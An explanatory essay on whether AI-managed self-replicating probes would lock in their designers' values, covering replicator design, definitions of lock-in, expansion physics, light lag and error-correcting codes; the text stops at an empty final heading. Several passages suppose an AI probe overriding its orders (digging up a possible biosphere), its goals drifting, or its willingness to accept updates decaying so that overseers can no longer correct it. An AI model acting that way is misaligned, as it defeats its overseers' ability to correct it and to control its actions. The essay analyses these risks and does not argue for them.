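# Would space colonization by AI-managed probes lock in the values of their designers?

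## The question, the machines and the meaning of lock-in

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star, builds industry there from local material and makes copies of itself that travel on to other stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. No one has built one. If one worked, a single launch could in principle settle a whole galaxy, and the probes would soon be too far away for anyone on Earth to supervise. Whether the first probe's goals would survive the journey is a separate question from whether the engineering is possible.

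Suppose an AI-managed probe reaches a star 1,000 light-years away. Its designers (the people, states, firms or AI systems that decided its goals) instructed it to build copies of itself and to leave living things alone. The only moon with metal that is easy to mine has an ocean under its ice, and in the ocean the AI finds chemical structures that grow and divide but pass on nothing like genes. The designers never considered such a thing. The AI can ask them, but the answer would take 2,000 years to arrive because of light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on any message. So the AI has to decide for itself whether the structures are alive. Its copies may inherit that decision, and so may their copies. How much of the designers' values would remain after a million such decisions depends on how the probes reproduce and what can alter their goals.

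### The self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so one would expect machines to produce ever simpler machines. Living things, however, produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the ages they have become more elaborate. The solution that von Neumann gave in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, in lectures of December 1949, has four components. A constructor, A, takes a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from loose parts. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order. The last component is a tape, written φ(A + B + C), which holds the description of the other three. Reproduction then takes three steps:

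1. C starts B, which turns the one tape into two.
2. C starts A, which reads one of the tapes as instructions, uses it up and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining tape to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring has everything it needs to repeat the process. The parent has lost its tape, but if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can build again, as a probe would have to do to send out many copies. Although the tape describes the machine that reads it, von Neumann avoided circularity by first defining A, B and C to work on the description of any machine X, and only then substituting A + B + C for X. A real probe could use a less general constructor. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes the verdict that a constructor able to build anything is "absurdly overkill" for plain self-replication.

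A executes the tape, and B copies it without regard to its meaning. A random change to the tape therefore appears in the machinery of the next generation (a generation is one round of copying), as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which applies the scheme to self-improving AI. Von Neumann added another component, D, which can be any machine and takes no part in the copying. A random change to the section of the tape that describes A, B or C makes the offspring sterile, but if the change is in the section that describes D, the offspring reproduces as well as its parent did and passes the altered D to all its descendants.

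A probe's goals naturally belong in D. A fault that ruins the constructor stops the probe from copying itself, but a fault in the rule about living things does not slow the copying at all. The division would be less clean in practice, because the same AI would hold the goals and run the factory, and some damage to the goals would wreck the factory too. But replication itself would not weed out a changed goal that left the factory working.

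Von Neumann's machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts and never faces a choice, but a probe has to find ore, refine it and cope with whatever else is there. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) sorts AI probes into four types, which need different kinds of judgement. An "Explorer" carries out a predefined science mission in a system with known properties, for which a good script might be enough. A "Philosopher" devises its own research in unexplored circumstances, within limits such as planetary protection. A "Founder" prepares the ground for a colony, and an "Ambassador" handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence on humanity's behalf. The probe at the icy moon has to be both a Philosopher and a Founder.

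Proposals to put a mind of that kind on board are decades old. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) cites a 1986 proposal by Frank Tipler for a probe that would carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from star to star. AGI here means AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a small craft carrying an AGI and general-purpose nanoscale robots, which would build an industrial base and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, says that a self-replicating probe needs a sufficiently capable AI to function, but that its makers must limit that AI's power to do harm. Such a limit is itself a goal that has to be preserved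 each time the probe copies itself.

### What counts as lock-in

Writers on the long-term future use the term "lock-in" for the moment when such matters become settled, but they define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it in close to its everyday sense, to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. His book *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) is mainly about catastrophe and describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Some of these futures still contain a civilisation. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions by the group Formation Research, recounts that Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to leave, those that a few enforce on the rest, and those that their misguided inhabitants desire.

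*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run state was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats things like the weather as chance. The definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and it doesn't require change to be impossible. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not be eternal, so one that lasts a billion years and ends when the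 civilisation meets aliens still counts.

The two definitions apply differently to the probe. Suppose that its AI has every technical means to rewrite the rule about living things and a firm disposition never to do so. Whether the rule is "almost impossible to change", in Ord's sense, depends on whether an AI can do what it will never want to do. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition for this reason. Applying it requires saying which entities have which options, and that is hard when those entities were designed to be averse to certain changes. Under their own definition, the rule is clearly locked in, because a change is very improbable whatever the reason. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly freezes its current opinions from one that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument and is simply unlikely to change its mind.

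MacAskill calls this the best definition available but still prefers another term. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no way out, which excludes rulers who could change their society but never do, and MacAskill regards those as central cases. Defining a locked-in state as one that persists does not help much. A society confined to endless cycles of boom and bust keeps changing, yet its range of futures is narrow. Similarly, whether the United States or China comes to dominate after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything) could shape the far future even if the victor's form of government later changed beyond recognition. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable".

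MacAskill therefore speaks of persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it could easily have failed to occur, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. The concept is useful for probes because it allows degrees. Probes' goals might shift somewhat over ten thousand generations and still be far closer to those of their own designers than to those of any other probes' designers. MacAskill's general estimate is also one of degree, that the variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

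### How goals could change

Four processes could move a probe's goals away from its designers' goals, and a defence against one may be useless against the others.

The simplest is damage to stored data. Radiation flips a bit in the file that holds the rule about living things, and the copier duplicates the fault. Error correction remedies this by storing data with enough redundancy to detect and undo damage.

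Learning can change an AI's goals even if none of its data is corrupted. To act competently at a new star, the AI must learn facts and adjust its habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread over many heuristics and intuitions rather than stored separately. If the same holds for the AI, new experience may shift its values. Error correction would not prevent this, because it only ensures that the machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. After a century of studying the ocean, the AI might mean something different by "alive", and the new meaning could reflect a better understanding of what the designers intended. Value drift covers only changes that the earlier self would not have endorsed, and it can be hard to tell whether a change is of that kind.

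Selection among lineages can shift the overall mix of goals without any probe changing its own. Suppose some probes read the rule strictly and spend centuries looking for metal elsewhere, while others decide that the structures are mere chemistry and start digging. If the diggers launch their copies sooner, after enough generations most probes in the galaxy will descend from diggers. The initial variation could come from damage, learning or a disagreement among designers. Once offspring inherit it, the mix can shift even if every probe stays faithful to its parent. Zhang and colleagues note that von Neumann's machines would undergo Darwinian evolution if they had heritable changes of this kind.

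The remaining process is deliberate revision, in which an AI might rewrite its own goals or receive new instructions from home. Designers may want to leave room for this. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection. But a deliberate revision can also end change, if little could undo it afterwards. MacAskill gives the example of someone who adopts both a preference to obey a certain religious teacher and a preference to keep that preference.

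### Four outcomes

Depending on which of these processes dominate, the long run could look like any of four futures.

In the first, uniformity, one fixed set of values holds everywhere, and a probe in another galaxy would make the same decision about the icy moon as the original. This does not require the colonies to stay in touch. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an expedition with stable values can remain true to the original on its own, and that algorithms fixed in advance could settle any differences in procedure when two branches meet.

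In a patchwork, values are just as fixed but differ by region, depending on who settled each one. A patchwork would last best under defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it.

Competition is the outcome in which probes whose goals made them good at spreading hold most of the stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes "locust" value systems, which aim only to acquire and consume resources. The designers' values would then matter little, except where they happened to help expansion.

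Under governed change, values keep developing, but within rules that the designers set at launch. MacAskill explicitly says that the values that could persist include those containing a procedure for their own revision. Governed change also includes the nightwatchman, a proposed superintelligence on every probe that would enforce a short list of universal rules and accept updates to them from legitimate authorities.

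Only some of these outcomes would lock in the designers' values. Uniformity would lock in the values of one group of designers, and a patchwork those of several groups, each in its own region. Governed change would preserve a procedure but leave the results open. Competition could make the future quite predictable without preserving anyone's intentions. Finnveden and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that moral reflection reliably leads every intelligent species or machine to the same goal. Probes everywhere would then come to agree whatever their makers had told them. The result would resemble uniformity, but choosing the first probe's goals would have locked in nothing.

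Conversely, a launch can lock something in even if no set of values wins. Suppose a hundred groups send probes in a hundred directions, each with its own goals. Before the launches, a treaty or a world government could have imposed common rules on all of them. Afterwards, nobody can catch up with the probes to do so. Finnveden and colleagues list this as an example of a lock-in event, alongside human extinction, because many independent waves of colonisation depart and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This need not be global value lock-in, since all hundred sets of values remain. The launches lock in the lack of any common authority. Uniformity is then very unlikely without a general convergence or a conquest, and shared rules for governed change are possible only if all hundred groups agreed on them before departure. Either a patchwork or competition could still follow.

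It can also be hard to say when such an event is complete. As the physicist Jay Olson notes in *Capturing the cosmos*, a group can't change its mind after a launch, but a later launch by somebody else can still undo the result. If one group's probes travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light and a rival's at 51 per cent, the rival reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier. By Olson's reckoning, that could be enough time to capture the whole galaxy, and a thousand-year head start for the slower group would make no difference. The ownership of distant galaxies therefore stays unsettled as long as anyone can send faster probes.

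## Physical calculations: how fast probes could spread and how far orders would lag

The time available to overtake or redirect a launch depends on how fast the probes travel, how many leave at once and how often they stop. Much later writing on these questions, including MacAskill's, draws on a calculation in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They aimed to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also settle other galaxies with relatively few resources. This would sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations if intelligent life is at all common.

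They used "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to do whatever already happens in nature, including self-copying and intelligence. They also assumed that machines will be able to do any task that people can do, so a project's size alone is no obstacle.

### Six hours of sunlight

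The scheme begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They power automated machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is usable and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential, and the machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. The collectors then form a swarm around the Sun.

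Armstrong and Sandberg have the swarm power fixed electromagnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes, because a rocket would have to carry its own fuel and more fuel to push that fuel. They assume that half of the energy ends up in the probes.

The replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself, weighs about 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. This small figure is based on biology, since an acorn can weigh one gram and still build a large structure that makes more acorns. DNA holds nearly 10²¹ bits per gram, and at that density a few grams would be enough to store the AI and its blueprints. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit, from a probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very conservative assumptions. That probe would need 500 years to make a copy.

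No launcher waits at the far end, so the probe needs a rocket after all, to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed as

Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)],

where c is the speed of light, I measures how much thrust the fuel yields, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass afterwards, here 30 grams. Because the masses enter only through a logarithm, a little more speed costs a great deal more fuel. A fusion probe needs about 14 tonnes at the start to brake from 80 per cent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes to brake from 99 per cent.

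Dust could also destroy some probes. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most that the assumed probe can survive. For one probe to arrive on average, the designers must launch R = exp(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies, R is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. At the lower speeds, two probes are enough.

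| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Solar output needed, 30 g replicator | Solar output needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six-hour figure therefore applies to the fusion probe. It expresses the launch energy as the time the whole swarm would have to power the launchers. Building the swarm takes decades, and the longest crossings take billions of years.

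The probes' route matters more than their energy needs for whether their goals persist. In Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal, each probe flies straight to its target galaxy, builds a new swarm there, and launches probes at nearly every star. The whole expansion would take two or three generations of probes, whereas a wave crossing the Milky Way in hops of ten light-years would take about ten thousand. If the direct route is feasible, copying errors and selection among lineages would have very few generations in which to change the probes' goals, at least during the expansion itself.

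### Which assumptions carry the result

The energy required rises in proportion to the replicator's mass, so a heavier machine could increase the time needed from hours to millennia, which is still short compared with the journey. It matters more whether a replicator can be built at all. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the hardest step is mining local material and building a copy, which is usually described in a single sentence. On Earth, concentrating ore depends on gravity, water and air. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making the lining requires a furnace. NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory assumed that the machines could make 90 to 96 per cent of their own parts, but the remainder consists of the most difficult items, such as semiconductors, sensors and precision bearings. Engineers also have no experience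 of machines ageing for more than about 50 years.

Marinko accepts that physics does not forbid such a probe and asks to see a worked process for even one metal. The acorn is only a partial answer, because although it shows that a gram of matter can direct the building of something huge, it needs soil, water and air, and an oak does not make microchips. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for engineered organisms in place of conventional machinery. Still, if each copy needs parts from home, a larger energy budget would not make the scheme work.

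The 31-year schedule for Mercury looks optimistic for a different reason, waste heat. Pulling the planet apart takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If most of that work falls in the last four years, and the machinery gives off only as much heat as the energy it uses for lifting, Mercury's surface would have to reach more than 7,000 °C to radiate that heat away, which is hotter than the Sun's surface. The builders would need radiators much larger than the planet, or more time. Taking a few centuries longer would hardly change the date of arrival in another galaxy, but it would give other people more time to object.

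Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion for each of the farthest galaxies. They conclude that travel beyond the Local Group (our galaxy and the 54 others gravitationally bound to it) would then become problematic. Their formula implies a less severe limit, because 31 probes would still be enough for a galaxy a tenth as far away. But the probe's cross-section has the same exponential effect, and they set it at one square centimetre for the cruise. At that width, a 15-tonne probe as dense as water would be 150 kilometres long. A shield flying ahead of the probe would allow a more practical shape, but their calculation leaves shielding out.

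Space inside a galaxy is much dustier than the space between galaxies. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that dust would melt and crater the surface of a fast probe even on the short trip to Alpha Centauri. According to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018), radiation from the oncoming gas would degrade unprotected electronics within hours, and a shield might weigh hundreds of grams or more, many times as much as the replicator. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) suggests that large craft could send a cloud of fine particles ahead to destroy incoming grains, but for very light probes it proposes only making them narrow and sending many of them. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that a direct launch from the Sun may be unfeasible and suggest staging points several thousand light-years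 outside the galaxy, which would add a generation or so.

Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the expansion of space gradually slows any coasting craft. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe launched at half the speed of light and left to coast travels about 4 billion light-years. Ord's analysis implies that a probe that keeps regaining its speed travels about 8 billion, which puts eight times the volume of space within reach. To regain speed, it would have to keep thrusting or break the journey into shorter trips. If each stop means building a new probe, slow colonization must trade reach against the number of times its goals are copied.

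Astronomical observations provide a rough check on these calculations. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on a website about interstellar flight, describes a preprint by the astronomer David Kipping. He finds earlier models too complicated and uses only three quantities: how often launches happen, how fast the wave of probes spreads and when the first launches become possible. At a tenth of light speed, one launch per 240,000 galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. We see no sign of this, so either the builders of such probes are extraordinarily rare or something stops the probes. The observations fit both explanations, so they don't settle the dispute between Marinko and the optimists.

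### Light lag

Suppose that the probes do work. The lag on any order then quickly passes anything that human institutions have dealt with.

| Destination | One-way lag | Earliest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 years | about 150,000 years |
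| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

Voyager 1, the most distant working spacecraft, reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026, just after it stopped sending data. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft", project manager Suzanne Dodd says in Foust (2026), *Light-day journey*. Engineers were still diagnosing the problem at the end of the month, according to Tangermann (2026), *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*.

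Engineers have repaired Voyager 1 from a distance before. In late 2023, a failed chip corrupted about 3 per cent of the memory in one of its onboard computers. Engineers moved the affected code elsewhere in the memory, sent the new version, and waited some 45 hours to learn whether it had worked, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026). The delay meant they couldn't watch the repair and step in if it went wrong, but their message still changed what the spacecraft did from then on.

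The example shows that light lag prevents people from supervising a probe at interstellar distances but still lets them update it. Supervising a probe means seeing what it does, judging it and correcting it before the damage is permanent, which requires signals to make at least one round trip. An update only requires a one-way message with new instructions.

The delay rules out timely punishment as well as supervision. If the AI at the icy moon, 1,000 light-years away, digs up the ocean against its orders, Earth finds out 1,000 years later, and any craft it then sends needs more than 1,000 years to get there. Copies of the AI could have left for other stars about 2,000 years before the craft arrives. Overseas empires managed with lags of months, but a penalty that arrives after 2,000 years cannot stop the act, and it deters only an AI that cares about consequences that far off.

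### Catching a probe with a message

Suppose the designers change their minds T years after launch and send a correction. The probe travels at a fraction v of light speed. At time t after launch it has covered vt light-years, while the signal has covered t − T. The signal catches up when the two are equal, which gives

t = T/(1 − v), at a distance of vT/(1 − v) light-years.

If the designers send a correction T = 10 years after launch, a probe travelling at half the speed of light receives it 20 years after launch, 10 light-years from home. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed receives it after 1,000 years, 990 light-years from home, though only about 140 years have passed on board because fast-moving clocks run slow. The signal reaches this faster probe with its wavelength stretched 14 times, so the designers must have fitted a receiver that can pick it up. Sending the correction on a second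 spacecraft would take longer, since one that left ten years after the faster probe at 99.5 per cent of light speed would have to travel almost 2,000 light-years to catch up.

The distances matter less than whether a correction arrives before the probe starts to build, because a probe does little in flight. A light signal sent at launch arrives D(1/v − 1) years before the probe, where D is the distance in light-years and v is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For the icy moon, this margin is 1,000 years at half the speed of light and 10 years at 99 per cent. For Andromeda, it is 25,000 years even at 99 per cent, several times the length of recorded history. Designers could debate the probe's goals for that long after launch and still get a correction there first.

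A correction can overtake a wave of probes far more easily if the probes stop to build at every star. If each hop is 10 light-years, the probes cruise at 99 per cent of light speed and making a copy takes 500 years, as Freitas estimated, then each hop lasts 510 years and the wave advances at about 2 per cent of light speed. A correction sent 10 years after launch would reach the first probe at its first star, with 490 years of building left. A correction sent after 1,000 years would catch the front of the wave at 20 light-years, but it would catch a probe that never stopped only at 99,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way.

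Published estimates for the whole Galaxy also imply a slow front. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* quotes Tipler's range of 4 million to 300 million years for self-replicating probes to explore it. Over a path of 100,000 light-years, that is an average speed of 2.5 to 0.03 per cent of light speed. Hopping from star to star means copying the goals thousands of times, though the probes stay within easy reach of new orders. Direct flight requires very little copying, but a late correction has much farther to travel.

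In either case, the probe has to receive updates and obey them. The radio telescopes in MacAskill's sketch for Forethought would let it receive them. Obedience is harder to ensure, because willingness to accept updates is one of the probe's goals and, like any other, can decay or be selected against. The designers can repair almost everything else while that willingness lasts, but further updates have no effect once it is gone. They must also decide in advance who may send updates, since a probe that obeys any convincing signal would serve whoever controlled the transmitter.

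### When messages stop arriving

The expansion of the universe eventually puts distant probes beyond the reach of updates. In the standard cosmological model, distant galaxies recede ever faster, so a signal sent too late never reaches them. Ord calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". Its radius is now 16.5 billion light-years, measured in present-day distances, and it holds roughly 20 billion galaxies. About three of them become unreachable every year.

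A round trip at light speed is possible only within half that radius, about 8.2 billion light-years, which takes in around 2 billion galaxies. A probe that went farther could never get a report of its arrival back to Earth. The limit is tighter for a probe that wants advice on arrival, because the outward flight, the question and the answer must each cover the same distance. Even travelling at almost the speed of light, such a probe could ask Earth a question and receive the reply only within a third of the radius, or 5.5 billion light-years. Fewer than one in twenty-five of the galaxies within the full radius are that close, and in the rest the probe must settle the status of its icy moons without ever hearing back.

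One-way orders remain possible for longer. Ord calculates what share of the galaxies now in reach would be lost if a civilisation delayed setting out, and the same share could no longer receive a message sent from Earth after that delay. The loss is about 0.02 per cent after a million years, 20 per cent after a billion and 80 per cent after 10 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group remains in reach. Every other group of galaxies becomes isolated at about the same time, so relay stations would not help. Ord concludes that there is little need to hurry, because a year's delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of what we could reach, and even a tiny improvement in the plan would make up for that.

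Ord estimates that nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before they become isolated from each other. He sees this as the period in which a civilisation would have to keep its outposts' goals in harmony and set each of them on a good course. Afterwards nobody outside a group could correct its values, but nobody could invade it either. Values could still change through events inside a group, but no value system could spread from one group to another, so a patchwork of different values would be permanent at the scale of whole groups.

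All of these limits assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord notes that the evidence fits this model but does not yet exclude others, and that without acceleration the number of galaxies in reach would have no finite limit. Centauri Dreams' *A Reversal of Cosmic Expansion* (2025) discusses a study in which Young-Wook Lee of Yonsei University and colleagues argue that the expansion may be slowing. If the slowdown is real and continues, the deadline for sending orders could disappear, although each order would still take millions or billions of years to arrive.

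## Coding theory and engineering: can a goal be copied without error?

A probe that can no longer receive corrections depends on the copy of its goals that it carries. Suppose this copy is a file, perhaps the trained weights of an AI that can judge whether something is alive. Radiation damages the file over millions of years, and every new generation of probes needs its own copy. Engineers have worked on both problems since the 1940s, and much of what they know can be expressed as arithmetic.

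### Voting and codes

The crudest defence is to store every bit three times and let the majority decide. At regular intervals the probe compares the three copies and resets any that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a probability p of flipping between one comparison and the next, and the copies fail independently, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of them flip together. The probability of that is

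3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

With p at one in a million, the vote fails about 3 times in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to flip together, which has a probability of about 10p³, or one in 100 quadrillion. Two-thirds more storage therefore makes failure about 300,000 times less likely. Comparing the copies matters as much as having them, because unrepaired damage builds up. A probe that compared its three copies a thousand times less often would have about a thousand times as many failed votes over the same period.

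Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* reviews codes that need less extra data than repetition, for use in a self-replicating machine on the Moon. One of the simplest, the (7,4) Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The three checks can pass or fail in eight combinations, one of which means that nothing is wrong, while each of the others identifies one of the seven bits as the faulty one. The Reed–Solomon code that spacecraft use to send data home adds 32 bytes to every 223, or about 14 per cent, and can repair any 16 damaged bytes.

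Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 sets the limit to such savings. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and a memory that decays between writing and reading counts as a channel. As long as the designers store data at a rate below the capacity, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as they like, provided that they encode long enough blocks at once. If each bit flips with probability p, the capacity per stored bit is

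1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a p of one in a million this is 0.99998, so in principle 0.002 per cent of extra storage would be enough, compared with 200 per cent for triple copies. The theorem only shows that good codes exist, but according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* the best modern ones come close to the limit. The theorem does not bring the error probability to exactly zero, so any fixed amount of redundancy fails if the probe has to preserve the file for long enough.

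The AI must also run correctly, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. Even the circuits that count the votes can fail. Von Neumann (1952) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that a computer made of such parts can still be reliable. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires meant to carry the same bit. After each step, a small circuit called a restoring organ takes wires from the bundle in random groups of three and outputs each group's majority. If 5 per cent of the wires are wrong and each majority gate errs once in a thousand times, a first restoring organ reduces the share of wrong wires to about 0.8 per cent and a second to about 0.1 per cent. The error rate therefore stays low instead of growing with each step.

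Computing reliably with faulty gates requires only modest overhead. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), if the gates fail independently and rarely enough, a circuit of N gates has a reliable counterpart with on the order of N log N gates. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic overhead, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). Similarly, a computation of w steps takes about w log w steps to run reliably, so going from 10¹⁵ steps to 10³⁰ only doubles the overhead per step.

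Reliable computing requires parts with an error rate below a certain limit. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) gives a bound by Evans and Schulman, which works out to an error rate of about 21 per cent for gates with three inputs. Above that rate, no arrangement of such gates computes reliably. Working chips are far below the limit, although a factory that had degraded over many generations might eventually produce chips that come close to it.

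### A petabyte for a billion years

In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, a reader asked how much redundancy a real file would need. Suppose the file holds a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) and the chance of any error over a billion years must stay below 1 per cent. Finnveden answered with a rough calculation that assumes one error per 256 megabytes of computer memory per month, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. *Cosmic rays*, a thread on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, traces the monthly figure to IBM studies of the 1990s. Finnveden also assumes that the computer resets every bit to the majority value of its copies once a day.

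| Copies of each bit | State of the file after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | On the order of a million wrong bits in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Voting inside one computer can't protect data from an earthquake or an accidental deletion, so Finnveden adds backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy on any day, and someone replaces a lost copy within a day, the chance that at least one copy always exists over a billion years is 99.96 per cent. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

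The starting figure for bit flips is old and describes ordinary memory chips on Earth, where the atmosphere stops much of the radiation, so it could be far too low for a probe. But a higher rate would hardly change the conclusion. If bits flipped a hundred times as often, five copies would leave about a hundred errors in the petabyte after a billion years, and seven copies would reduce the chance of even one error to about one in two million.

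A more serious condition is that somebody must keep supplying power and replacing worn-out hardware. As Finnveden notes, no code can recover data from a hard drive that has lost its magnetism. A probe may be able to service its own computers once it has built its factory, but it has no factory in flight. If it could not even refresh its memory on the 2.5-million-year trip to Andromeda, about 1.4 per cent of the stored bits would flip at Finnveden's error rate. A single majority vote among five copies on arrival would leave some 200 billion errors. By Shannon's formula, an ideal code could still recover everything with about 12 per cent extra storage. After a billion years without repairs, however, each bit would be almost as likely to be wrong as right, and no practical amount of redundancy would help.

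Probes bound for the farthest galaxies must therefore repair their memories in flight. Marinko points out that repair systems also age, as atoms diffuse through solder joints, whiskers of tin and zinc grow, and radiation makes materials brittle. So the direct route, which needs hardly any copying, requires much longer unattended storage than hopping from star to star.

### When copies fail together

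All these figures come from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. Other shared causes can be much harder to notice. Rauch describes in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* how a supplier of ceramic for Intel's early memory chips used water contaminated by waste from a uranium mine upstream. At IBM, radioactive polonium got into the nitric acid used to make a memory chip, and the chip's error rate rose. If a computer had voted among five copies on five chips from the same bad batch, all five would have been less reliable than its designers assumed.

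Chips also share their surroundings. O'Gorman and colleagues at IBM found that memory error rates depend on altitude, as one would expect if cosmic rays cause the errors. The number of slow neutrons, which also cause errors in chips, can double on rainy days, according to Physics World's *Cosmic challenge*. Such fluctuations do more harm than the average error rate suggests. Suppose radiation is a hundred times its normal level on one day in every hundred. The average error rate only doubles, but a vote among five copies fails in proportion to the cube of the error rate, so it fails about 10,000 times as often. In Finnveden's example, the chance of losing some part of the petabyte within a billion years would rise from one in 10,000 to about 60 per cent. The designers could compensate by using seven or nine copies, but they would have to know in advance that they needed them.

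Extra copies don't help if the error precedes the copying. If the master file contains a mistake, or the AI accepts a bad update, every copy will contain the same error and the vote will preserve it. Extra copies also don't protect against a flaw in the checking program. Voting relies on errors occurring independently in different copies, which is a reasonable assumption for damage from stray particles but a poor one for design faults or sabotage.

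To guard against local disasters, *AGI and Lock-in* recommends storing copies far apart and replacing any that are damaged or destroyed. Such disasters are rare and usually easy to notice, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy all the copies. A fleet of probes is even safer than an institution on Earth, because hardly anything could strike several stars at once. But repairs take longer. If a probe loses its file and the nearest intact copy is 10 light-years away, the request and the reply take 20 years instead of Finnveden's one day. Five such sites would still offer the same 99.96 per cent over a billion years, as long as each lost its copy no more than about once in 3,400 years. However, a neighbour could also send a false file, so each probe needs a way to authenticate what it receives.

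The same reader also wondered whether a civilisation that devoted 96 per cent of its storage to redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden answered that this depends on how much data it protects. Backing up everything 25 times over would be a heavy burden, but backing up a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little storage. A probe's goals are among the crucial files, so designers have little reason to leave them unprotected to save space.

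### Counting generations

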